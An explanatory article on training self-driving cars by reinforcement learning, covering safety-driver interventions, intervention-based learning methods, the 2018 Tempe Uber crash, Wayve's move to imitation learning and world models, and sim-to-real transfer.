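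| Trial | Vehicle and place | Speed | Other traffic | Safeguard | Driving used for learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedmiller and colleagues, run in 2006 | Robot car, Stanford | – | None | Fallback controller | Under 20 min | Followed a GPS path without failures |
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Renault Twizy, private road | Up to 10 km/h | None during learning | Safety driver | 195.5 m in 15 min, best run | Drove 250 m without an intervention |
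| Cao and colleagues, 2023 | Experimental vehicle, shown at the Beijing Olympics | – | – | Existing policy as default | – | Matched or beat the default; timing of updates unclear |

The confirmed evidence therefore amounts to at most 72 minutes of reported training, across Wayve's 37-minute run from pixels and the two shorter runs in the table. Both teams must have driven more than this while preparing their cars, but these are the only training runs with published times in which a full-size car clearly learned on board. None of them involved traffic.

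### When a crash is cheap

Small vehicles can practise much more freely. FastRLAP, a 2023 system from the University of California, Berkeley, let a small radio-controlled car practise on race courses, using camera images and resetting itself after collisions. It started with a network already trained on navigation recordings from other robots, and within 20 minutes of practice it was lapping at close to the speed of a human driver using a similar camera view. On one-tenth-scale race cars, RL has also learned corrections to a conventional controller in 20 minutes, cutting lap times by up to 11.5% compared with the best earlier method. LaND, a Berkeley project from 2020, used a sidewalk robot with a person following it. Each time the person stopped the robot, the software recorded the camera image and the actions that had led to the disengagement. A network learned to predict which actions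 would lead to another disengagement, and the robot used these predictions to avoid them. Developers can often let a small car crash and try again, but a full-size car has far more energy at the same speed and carries people, so they have to stop most mistakes before the car can learn from them.

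## How does a safety driver limit what a learning car may do?

In a trial like Wayve's, the safety driver stops a mistake before it becomes an accident, ends the episode so that the software has a failure to learn from, and drives the car back to a place where it can try again. These jobs can conflict, because a driver who takes over at the first wobble keeps the car safe but gives the software little data from the off-centre positions where it most needs practice. Waiting longer provides more of that data but increases the risk.

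### The driver's judgement is the limit

In constrained RL, engineers write a cost and a limit on that cost into the training objective. The algorithm that Kendall and colleagues used had neither. Apart from an automatic stop above 10 km/h, the only limit on the car was the safety driver's decision to take over.

Leaving the decision to a person helps because a driver can recognise dangers that nobody thought to define in code. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) also let a person define danger when they trained programs to play video games. They called an action catastrophic if the human overseer found it unacceptable even at the start of training. They wrote that a car can be allowed to drive slowly while it learns, but not to hit a pedestrian.

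The drawback is that nobody can inspect the driver's limit, because it exists only in the driver's head. It may also change with tiredness or with a new driver. Engineers can't work it out by counting interventions, because the count doesn't show how close the car came to harm each time. A budget of 0.02 collisions per episode may be the wrong number, but engineers can at least compare the results with it.

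### What an intervention costs the policy

Because Wayve's reward had no penalty term, an intervention reduced the policy's return only by removing the rewards that would have followed. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same reward *r* at every step, that loss is at most 10*r*, or the reward for about one second of driving.

An intervention that lies *n* steps ahead costs less:

$$\text{cost} = \gamma^{n}\,\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

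This comes to 3.5*r* for an intervention one second ahead, 1.2*r* at two seconds and 0.05*r* at five.

These figures determine how much speed is worth giving up to avoid an intervention. Suppose the car will run off the road at a bend in two seconds unless it slows down now. If it keeps its speed, it collects 8.8*r* before the driver takes over. If it slows down for two seconds and then drives on as before, it collects less during those two seconds but also gets the 1.2*r* that comes afterwards. Slowing down scores better than the intervention only if the car slows by less than about 14%. This break-even point is 54% if the bend is one second away and only 0.5% if it is five seconds away.

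This did little harm at 10 km/h. At 110 km/h, however, a car needs about 53 metres to stop, even when braking at 0.9 g, near the limit of its tyres on a dry road. Without braking, it covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. Training a policy with the same reward and discount factor would do little to encourage hard braking while there was still room to stop.

A worse problem arises when an obstacle permanently blocks the lane, because the car earns no further reward whether it stops itself or the safety driver stops it. The reward therefore doesn't encourage braking, and even favours driving on for the last few metres.

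Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would let an intervention deprive the car of up to 100 steps of reward, or ten seconds of driving. The car would then score better by standing still for five seconds than by driving on to an intervention five seconds ahead. However, the critic would have to predict rewards much further ahead from the same few minutes of data, and Wayve's team had found that 0.9 worked best in its simulator.

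Engineers can also penalize the software for each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward at the moment a human takes over. The software learns from the decision to intervene, so the human's correction need not be close to the best one.

### Why a takeover is an imperfect sign of danger

Two careful drivers may take over at different moments. Suppose one always takes over when the car is 50 cm off centre, and the other waits until 90 cm. If they share the work equally, half of the attempts that reach 50 cm end there and the rest continue. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the critic learns an average that matches neither driver.

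A driver also reacts with a delay, so the software may penalize the wrong action. Say the car drifts to the right for a second, the network begins to steer back to the left, and the driver takes over at that moment. The last action recorded before the takeover is the correction to the left, so the critic's estimate for a good action falls. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes this mismatch in experiments with a simulated car that learned under human supervision.

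Unnecessary takeovers are hard to identify in the data because the record looks the same whether the driver prevented a crash or the car would have recovered by itself. Letting the car continue would show whether the takeover was needed, but on a real road the driver is there to prevent that risk. Early takeovers can therefore teach the policy to avoid situations it could have handled.

The policy learns to avoid takeovers, which is not always the same as avoiding danger. If the driver fails to notice that the car passes cyclists too closely, each pass counts as a success. If the driver is nervous around lorries and takes over whenever one comes near, the policy may learn to stay back from all lorries.

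Exploration noise makes the driver's decisions harder still. A driver who cannot tell a random swerve from the start of a real departure has to treat both as dangerous. Beyond some level, more noise may reduce exploration, because the driver ends more episodes before the car reaches an unfamiliar position.

### Replacing the human overseer with a network

Supervising every moment of training takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues tried to reduce this time by training a second network to copy the overseer. They tested this on three Atari games, not on vehicles.

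For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learning program selected a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to predict which actions the human would have stopped. The Blocker replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The researchers set it to block an action even on weak evidence of danger, since a needless block does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

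In Pong and Space Invaders, the learning program caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Road Runner was harder because its dangers were more varied. The Blocker reduced deaths in that game from about one per 200 frames to one per 10,000, but the program kept finding situations in which the Blocker failed.

The team also trained programs that received large penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker to prevent them. These programs never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because a program that had avoided the forbidden area for long enough would forget that the area was bad and have to enter it again to relearn this. If a learning car behaved the same way, a long run without interventions would not be enough reason to remove the safety driver.

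Pong is much easier to supervise than traffic. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and they noted that some catastrophes in driving can't be prevented that way. The method also needs a task slow enough for a human to intervene, and traffic can't be run at half speed as a game can. The researchers estimated that their version of the method would need years of human time even for other Atari games.

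### Learning from the driver's correction

In Wayve's trial, the software registered that an episode had ended but did not learn from how the driver then steered. Other methods use that steering as a demonstration.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapted DAgger, an imitation learning method, for use with human drivers. Standard DAgger can switch control between the human and the network at random from one moment to the next. Kelly's team argued that this makes the controls seem to lag, so people overcorrect and provide poor examples. In their version, the human takes control when the car seems to be getting into danger and keeps it until the car is safe. The network then trains on these recoveries together with earlier recordings. This is still imitation learning, because the network copies the human and receives no reward.

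The team tested it on a real car, an MG GS, which had to weave between simulated stationary cars on a two-lane road. One person watched these cars on a display and corrected the policy with a second steering wheel and pedals. A separate safety driver watched the real car throughout, so the person teaching the policy, unlike Wayve's safety driver, did not also have to guard against accidents.

Each policy began with 10,000 recorded examples of human actions and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the policy trained only by behaviour cloning collided with a simulated car once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy had no failures of either kind. The published failure rates imply that the first two policies were each tested over about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy also drove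 a kilometre and its true average was two failures over that distance, as many as the DAgger policy had, it would have about a 14% chance of finishing without one. Kelly and colleagues warned that they had too little data from the car to draw firm conclusions.

Each time the human took over, the software also recorded how much the networks making up the policy disagreed. The average disagreement over the last quarter of the interventions became a warning threshold. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above this threshold as when it started below it. Such a threshold could warn a safety driver before the car makes a visible mistake.

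Li and colleagues applied corrections to RL in a method they named Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). It uses no reward from the environment. When the human takes over, training raises the value estimate for the human's action and lowers the estimate for the action the policy proposed. Ordinary Q-learning updates then pass these estimates back to earlier moments. HACO also charges the policy a cost at the first step of each takeover:

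$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert \, \lVert a_h \rVert}$$

Here *a*<sub>n</sub> is the policy's action and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the human's, each a pair of numbers for steering and for acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposites. A policy that was already making the right correction when the human took over therefore gets a cost near 0, which reduces the harm from late takeovers. But the formula ignores the size of the actions. If neither the policy nor the human uses the pedals, a slight left turn by the policy has a cost of 0 even if the human had to turn hard left.

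Two further experiments showed why the cost needs this form. When the researchers assigned a flat cost of 1 to every takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point. When they removed the cost, it drove straight for the edge of the road, because each takeover supplied human actions with high estimated values. Neither policy completed any test route. Each experiment was run only once, but both results follow from what the objective rewards.

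The main experiment used the MetaDrive driving simulator, with a person at a steering wheel and pedals. The policies then drove test routes without human help.

| Method | Steps of driving data | Collisions during training | Test routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with a fixed collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| Behaviour cloning from recordings | 36,000 | – | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
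| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |

HACO performed as well as ordinary RL while using about a thirtieth of the data and having about a ninetieth of the collisions. Training took about 50 minutes, and the human was in control for 28% of the steps. HG-DAgger did far worse in these tests than in Kelly's. Li's team attributed this to the small number of human corrections, which were given no extra weight in training.

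Even with a person watching and ready to take over, the simulated car hit something about once every 100 seconds of training. That rate would be unacceptable in any on-road trial, even though some of the objects it hit were traffic cones.

How the human intervened also affected the result. When the person took over less often and for longer stretches, the trained policy completed only 40% of the test routes. The policies also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, which the researchers attributed to the human supervisors usually intervening by slowing the car down.

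### Newer ways to use interventions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used a related method to train a policy outside the simulator, on an unmanned ground vehicle. Their software assigns +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to moments when nobody intervened. It estimates a range of possible values for each action, not just an average. "Unmanned ground vehicle" can mean anything from a small robot to a car, so the work is evidence that a physical vehicle can learn from takeovers, but not clear evidence that a full-size car has done so on the road.

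*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) addresses late takeovers. It trains a driving model that also produces language, adding data from the second before each takeover, when the situation was already going wrong. The supervisor in its experiments was another driving policy, which took over under fixed conditions such as a likely collision. A software supervisor is more consistent than a person, so these experiments don't show how well the method copes with human delays.

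In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), the software calculates a risk score and starts a takeover when the score passes a threshold. The human then supplies the correct action. This could make the timing of takeovers more consistent between drivers, but only for dangers that the score captures. *UniIntervene++* goes further by training a separate program to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand control back, with a human as backup. Both approaches could reduce the supervisor's workload, but the supervisor must still react when the software misses something.

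### How much time the driver has

A safety driver can correct a mistake only if they have enough time to notice it and turn the wheel. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane when a bad steering command leaves it pointing 5 degrees to one side.

| Speed | Distance covered in one second | Time until the car crosses the lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.8 m | 3.5 s |
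| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 0.7 s |
| 110 km/h | 30.6 m | 0.3 s |

If the driver needs one second to notice the error and turn the wheel, the car is still well inside its lane at 10 km/h. At 50 km/h it has crossed the lane line, and at 110 km/h it has drifted sideways by most of a lane's width. A learning car on a faster road would need smaller exploratory movements or software that could stop them sooner than a person can.

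### The Tempe crash

These figures apply only if the driver is watching. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a multi-lane street. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the crash.

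The car's software detected and classified objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements around them, but the car was not learning by RL. The crash is relevant to RL trials because the company relied on a safety driver, as those trials do.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to avoid hard stops for false alarms and to let the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began.

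The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of operators. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles about five months before the crash. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software drove, partly to avoid radar interference, which left a single person responsible for emergencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision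 in 17.

### Attention fades as the car improves

The operator chose to look at a phone, but even without one, people check automated systems less carefully than they should. They are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The NTSB cites research on simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes that found this pattern, known as automation complacency.

Early training may keep a safety driver alert because the car fails so often. In Wayve's best run, an episode ended about every 80 seconds. The Tempe operator, by contrast, had driven her route 73 times in autonomous mode and had gone more than 19 minutes without needing to take control. As a policy improves, interventions become rarer, and the driver becomes more likely to miss the next moment that needs one.

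A safety driver can learn how a frozen policy behaves, but when a car is learning on the road, each training update may change how it handles a familiar bend. Exploration noise can also cause a sudden error, so the driver has to stay ready for new mistakes even after 20 minutes of good driving.

Shorter shifts can help. Li and colleagues' human supervisors were only watching a simulator, but they still got at least three hours of rest after each experiment of about an hour. After the Tempe crash, Uber brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted the operators when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also lowered its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 metres a second, four times as far as Wayve's car could at its limit.

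## Why did Wayve move away from learning on the road?

By 2019, about a year after its lane-following trial, Wayve was driving through traffic in Cambridge with a frozen policy that had learned by imitating human drivers. A safety driver still sat in the car, but the policy no longer learned from the driver's interventions. Wayve's researchers wrote mostly about how scarce test-car time is and how to learn more from each hour. They also wrote that a good policy would need to learn from mistakes as well, and they did not reject RL.

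### The fleet Wayve imagined in 2018

When Wayve announced the lane-following result, it asked readers to imagine a fleet whose software started out 95% as good as a human driver. According to *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Wayve suggested that learning from interventions might raise this to 96% after a day, 98% after a week and 99% after a month, and that the cars might drive better than people after a few months.

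The forecast is hard to check because the percentages have no clear meaning. If they are the share of situations a car handles as well as a person, failures would fall from one in 20 to one in 100 within a month. A car in a city meets many situations in an hour, so it would still need frequent help at 99%.

Smart Cities Dive, a news site, suggested that distraction would be less of a problem in this kind of training because the safety driver has to be ready to teach the car. That may have been true in the first few days, but probably not once interventions became rare.

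### Trial and error on a server

Wayve also trained a policy with RL in 2018 without letting it explore on the road. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from late 2025, Kendall describes this work as the company's first *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next around the car.

Packt Hub, a technical publisher's news site, described how Wayve trained a driving policy on simulated drives. A variational autoencoder, the same kind of network as in the lane-following car, compressed images from recorded drives. A second network learned to predict the next compressed image from the current one and the car's action. The policy then practised by choosing an action, receiving the second network's prediction of the result, and choosing its next action from that prediction. A server could run many simulated drives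 at once, with nobody in a car.

Because this simulator was a neural network, the engineers could calculate how a small change in steering would alter the predicted drive and adjust the policy accordingly. The world model was tiny by later standards; Kendall recalls that it had 100,000 parameters and used images of 30 × 3 pixels. All its training data came from sunny days in Cambridge, but the resulting policy could also drive a real car in the rain.

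A simulator that learns from real driving can still be wrong about situations missing from its recordings. If the recordings contain no car running onto a verge, the network has to extrapolate what happens there, and RL may then favour an action that scores well only because the prediction is wrong. Packt Hub therefore overstated the case when it wrote that this approach leaves no major difference between simulation and reality.

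### Thirty hours of human driving

Wayve's 2019 system used no RL. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained it on about 27 hours of recordings, covering 613 km, of eight people driving wherever they liked in a European city. Maps in Wayve's post show that the city was Cambridge. The team used another three hours of recordings to help choose which networks to try on the road.

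The network had between 13 and 26 million parameters, compared with 10,000 in the lane-following car's network. One part had already learned from public image collections to identify objects and estimate distances. The rest learned to turn that information into steering and speed.

Copying alone cannot determine which way a car should go at a junction, because the same view may come before a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another. The team therefore also gave the network a command to go left, right or straight on, which is the "conditional" part of conditional imitation learning. With only three commands, the team had to test on streets laid out roughly in a grid.

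The network's output was a short motion plan for steering and for speed, each in the form of a straight line. Training reduced the gap between the line and what the human did next:

$$L = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{\Delta_n}\,\big(y_t + m_t\,\Delta_n - a_{t+n}\big)^2$$

Here *y* is the planned value now, *m* is how fast it should change, Δ is the time ahead and *a* is the human's steering or speed at that time. Suppose the network plans a speed of 20 km/h, rising by 4 km/h each second. Half a second later, the planned speed is 22 km/h. If the human was driving at 21 km/h at that point, the error is 1 km/h. The factor γ gives less weight to errors further ahead.

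Most recorded driving is nearly straight, so a network trained on the raw data would mostly learn to go straight. Hawke's team corrected this by giving rare steering angles more weight. If 90% of the frames fall in the middle tenth of the steering range, that tenth gets only 10% of the total weight, so each frame outside it counts 81 times as much as a frame inside it. The team then balanced speeds in the same way.

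Extra information could also make the policy worse. When the researchers gave the network the car's current speed, it learned to repeat that speed, because people rarely change speed much from one moment to the next. A stationary car therefore stayed stationary. This problem, called *causal confusion*, is easy to miss in recordings because repeating the current speed is nearly always correct. Trial and error would expose it quickly if the reward were forward speed, since a stationary car would receive no reward.

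The team had the same problem with *optical flow*, a measure of how parts of the image move between frames. They added random noise to this input about half the time during training, so the network could still use the motion information but could not rely on it alone.

### 34 kilometres on city streets

Hawke and colleagues tested nine versions of the policy on two routes, each about a kilometre long. Wayve's drivers had not driven either full route in the training data, but they had driven some sections. The versions drove 34.4 km in total. The safety driver decided when to take over, and an attempt ended early if the driver intervened five times. In separate runs, the car followed another vehicle that travelled at up to 15 km/h and stopped occasionally.

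| Input to the policy | Training data used | Distance without the lead vehicle | Metres per intervention | Successful stops behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | All | 5.1 km | 222 | 69% |
| Three cameras | All | 5.8 km | 306 | 65% |
| Three cameras and optical flow | All | 5.3 km | 253 | 81% |
| One camera | First 75% | 2.8 km | 154 | – |
| One camera | First 50% | 2.6 km | 67 | – |
| One camera | First 25% | 0.9 km | 44 | – |
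| One camera, no earlier image training | All | 0.8 km | 30 | – |

A dash means the team did not test stopping. Even at 306 metres per intervention, a 10 km trip would need about 33 interventions. The version that was best at stopping still failed to stop behind the lead vehicle about one time in five. The researchers wrote that the policies needed much more work before they could compare with human drivers, although the best drives covered nearly 2 km without help.

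The differences between the top three versions may be partly due to luck. The three-camera policy needed about 19 interventions and the one-camera policy about 23, over similar distances. However, the one-camera policy had no view of the nearside kerb and often cut the corner when turning.

The effect of more data is much clearer. The policy trained on half the data needed about 39 interventions in 2.6 km. But the researchers made the smaller datasets by discarding the most recent recordings, so the policies trained on them also lacked data from the months closest to the tests. All the policies drove better in conditions like those in the recordings, so the season may explain some of the gap.

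These results do not show that imitation beats RL, because nobody tested the two methods on the same task. The 2018 car followed a lane on an empty private road, while the 2019 car had to turn at junctions and deal with traffic. The imitation policy could do things the earlier car had never attempted, and its driving improved with data that was fairly easy to collect.

### Stated and likely reasons

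In its 2019 post, Wayve wrote that field trials take a lot of time and planning, so it wanted to learn as much as possible from each hour in a vehicle. It contrasted driving with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, and with an OpenAI robot that could run unattended for hours. Unlike a test car on a street, such systems can collect enormous amounts of experience.

Hawke and colleagues also called the time and safety measures needed to run a policy on a real car "a major constraint". They were writing about testing, which imitation policies need too, but on-road RL also needs the same supervised driving for training.

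Based on Wayve's own figures, a car going at the pace of the best RL run, including pauses, would cover less than 800 metres in an hour. The people who recorded the 2019 data averaged about 22 km an hour, and each of the 735,000 training frames came with a human action to copy. The distances are not equally useful for training, since only the RL car was practising on its own mistakes, but the human drivers covered nearly thirty times as much in an hour.

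The post presents RL as unfinished work. Wayve wrote that a robust policy requires learning from both demonstrations and interventions. It listed interventions as a possible training signal, along with the safety driver's corrective steering. Hawke's team also called learning from these corrections a "vital" direction for future research.

Wayve's publicity was less clear about whether the system learned from interventions. The policy in the 2019 paper learned only from demonstrations, but in a video quoted in Fleet Management Weekly's *Self-Driving Car Isn’t Being Taught How to Drive*, Kendall said that the company learned from every intervention. The video showed a car driving in Cambridge with 20 hours of training data. Kendall may have been describing another version of the system, or he may have meant that the engineers studied each intervention.

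In the Ingenia profile, Kendall later called the trial "a real breakthrough in reinforcement learning systems". In the podcast, he stressed how much data and computing a driving network needs and how important it is to learn efficiently. He did not explain in either interview why Wayve stopped training its cars on the road.

Two other reasons seem likely, although Wayve did not give them for the change. Kendall and colleagues had noted both problems in 2018. First, their reward contained no destination, whereas human recordings show how to follow a route. Second, interventions become rarer as a car improves. At the average speed of the recordings, a policy that needs help every 306 metres gives the software an intervention about every 49 seconds, while one that needs help every 10 km gives it one about every 27 minutes. In a Wayve talk, *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels*, Kembhavi (2025)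 similarly said that as visible errors become rare in testing, most miles on the road reveal little about dangerous situations.

### Larger world models

The 2019 tests had also shown that good results in an ordinary simulator could be misleading, because the one-camera policy drove much better in Wayve's own simulator than on the street. A simulator that learned from real recordings might match real streets more closely.

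Wayve's *MILE* system, described in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), combined a world model with imitation learning. It learned from 32 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The driver it copied was a program trained by RL, with access to a labelled overhead view that no real car has. MILE itself did not explore or receive rewards, so RL contributed only indirectly, by training the expert.

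Wayve began generating realistic video with *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023). The model converts video, text and driving actions into small units called tokens and is trained to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. An engineer can change the car's action and see a different continuation of the same scene. According to The Decoder, the model had nine billion parameters, 90,000 times as many as Kendall gave for the 2018 model, and was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

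*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several cameras at once, with scenes from the UK, the US and Germany. Engineers can specify where other road users are and how the car moves, so they can create situations that would be rare or dangerous on a street. The camera views have to agree, because if a cyclist appears in the front camera but vanishes from the side camera, a policy may react to a situation that could never happen.

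Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, according to MarkLines' *Wayve, UK, launches GAIA-3, to evaluate and validate autonomous driving AI safely*. The trade site Autonomous Vehicle International reported that engineers can use it to create dangerous variations of a scene or show the same scene from a different vehicle's cameras. Wayve says that results from early tests in GAIA-3 closely matched those from real driving. If the match holds for serious mistakes as well as ordinary driving, the company could find many faults before a policy reaches a car.

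### Does Wayve still use RL?

Engineers can use a world model without RL, either to test a frozen policy or to generate extra scenes for an imitation policy to learn from. They can also use it for RL by letting a policy practise in it through trial and error, as Wayve did in 2018.

Wayve presented GAIA-3 mainly as a testing tool but gave GAIA-2 a broader purpose. Wayve's chief scientist, Jamie Shotton, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the company wanted "more challenging test and training environments". Training environments could be used for RL, but Shotton did not say that Wayve used them that way.

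In the 2025 podcast, Kendall mentioned RL as a training method only when describing the 2018 world model. He also said that generative world models need a lot of computing, which would make millions of practice drives expensive. But he seems to expect simulated practice to become more important. He argued that a perfect simulator would solve self-driving, and compared it to AlphaGo, which searched simulated games of Go for good moves. It is unclear whether the policy in Wayve's current cars has had any RL training.

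### Learning between software releases

Wayve's public descriptions are consistent with a system that learns between releases. In *AI that drives change* (Welsch, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, Wayve's engineers describe training the network on thousands of processors in Microsoft's data centres, using recordings from test cars and simulated data. Each car's computer comes loaded with the trained network.

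Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve updates its large models "month on month" and adapts them to particular vehicles. The company looks for situations where the system performs poorly and gives them more attention in training. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the cars update themselves on the road, although Wayve does not say in them that the network's parameters stay fixed during a drive.

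Part of the 2018 forecast still holds under this arrangement, since driving by many cars helps to improve the policy. However, the policy now improves through repeated retraining instead of daily gains, and the recordings include far more than interventions. According to Ingenia, Wayve also collects data from its own drivers and from delivery vans run by companies such as Asda and Ocado.

Even a version tested before release can be hard to understand. Nissan plans to put Wayve's system in a people carrier, but Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions" (Shirouzu, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*). A network that changed during a drive would be even harder for his team to assess, because the version controlling the car would no longer be the one they had examined.

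### Supervised rides in London

Wayve raised $20 million in 2019 to start a pilot fleet in central London, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*. It has tested cars there with safety drivers since 2020. Its cars received private hire licences in August 2026, and on 3 September it began carrying members of the public with Uber.

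Wayve (2026) describes the cars as electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es that can take passengers anywhere in London except the airports. A customer who orders certain types of Uber ride may get one at no extra cost and can switch to an ordinary car before the Mach-E arrives. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel. Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London* that the driver keeps their hands off the wheel unless they need to intervene.

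*Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), reporting from the London Assembly's transport committee, says that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial. Uber's head of product, Wendy Lee, spoke of a fleet "in the order of dozens to start", more than the approval covered at launch. The licence requires a human supervisor in the car at all times, according to Engadget's *Uber launches first robotaxis in London (with human supervisors)*.

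Two days before the launch, a safety operator briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration for the news agency AFP, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Kaity Fischer, Wayve's head of business development, said the service was starting with safety operators because of such moments. Neither Uber nor Wayve could give a date for rides without a safety operator, and Transport for London told AFP that no company had yet begun the approval process for driverless vehicles.

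## Do driving policies trained in simulation work in real vehicles?

Policies trained by RL in simulation have steered full-size cars since 2019, mostly at under 40 km/h, on short routes and with little traffic. Researchers train the policy in a simulator, where it can crash safely, then freeze it and install it in a car. They call this step *sim-to-real transfer*, or *zero-shot* transfer if the policy gets no further training in the real vehicle.

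*Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2019) described an early real-world test by the Polish company deepsense.ai, Volkswagen and several universities. The team trained ten versions of a policy in the CARLA driving simulator, each for the equivalent of about 115 days of driving. The policy set the steering ten times a second, using a camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "turn left". A conventional controller held the speed constant.

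The researchers made more than 400 test drives on the road at 15 to 30 km/h, using nine routes with a total length of about 2.5 km. They measured the share of the distance that the car covered without the safety driver taking over.

### Where the simulator and the road differ

A simulator has a limited range of roads, surfaces and lighting, so a network can come to depend on details that real roads lack. Osiński's team first trained policies in two CARLA towns where every road had double-line markings. When the team then tried the policies on real footage, it found that they did not respond to single lines. New maps with single lines fixed the problem.

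The simulated car also responds differently from the real one. Many simulators use a *bicycle model*, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another, and assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways. The path then depends only on the steering angle δ and the wheelbase *L*, the distance between the axles:

$$\kappa = \frac{\tan \delta}{L}$$

Here κ is the curvature of the path, or one divided by the radius of the bend. To follow a bend with a 20-metre radius, a car with a 2.60-metre wheelbase needs a steering angle of 7.4 degrees, and a van with a 3.67-metre wheelbase needs 10.4 degrees. A policy that learned to steer the car would therefore turn the van too little.

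Engineers can measure a car's wheelbase, but other differences between simulated and real vehicles are harder to measure. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) point out that a tyre's behaviour changes with its temperature, pressure and load. They consider it infeasible to model all such effects accurately. Steering motors and brakes also take time to act. At 30 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres during a steering delay of 0.2 seconds.

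A policy can steer a real vehicle badly when engineers ignore these differences. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) tested a system for driving on roads and rough ground, which normally corrects for the vehicle's response. When they removed the correction and sent the policy's commands straight to the vehicle, it sometimes swung from side to side or turned late. On one run it missed the first bend of the test track, headed for an obstacle and stopped in front of it.

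Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. If simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, a policy may learn to force its way into gaps that a real driver would close. Osiński's team avoided this problem by training without moving cars or pedestrians. But the test streets had both, and the safety driver had to take over whenever a situation looked risky. Some of the takeovers they counted were therefore due to the lack of traffic in training rather than bad steering.

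*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying failure from tests of two CARLA-trained policies in an electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. At a stop sign, one policy needed the safety driver in 16 of 20 attempts, and in at least one of them the van failed to yield to a pedestrian at the crossing. The other policy had the same camera view and needed help in only four attempts, so Huang's team blames the reward used to train the worse one. Neither team trained a policy in simulated traffic and then tested it among many real drivers, which would be necessary to find out how much the difference between simulated and real human behaviour matters.

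### Varying the simulator

*Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator so much that the real world becomes one more variation. Osiński's team used ten weather settings and two levels of picture quality. They also added noise to the camera images, blurred them, changed their brightness and blanked out patches. A network that has to drive under all these conditions can't rely on details such as a particular shade of asphalt.

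Osiński and colleagues trained one version with a single weather setting, low picture quality and unaltered images. It learned faster in the simulator than the standard version but performed worst of the ten on the real car. This is fairly good evidence for varying the appearance of the simulated images, although the researchers warn that their road results were noisy.

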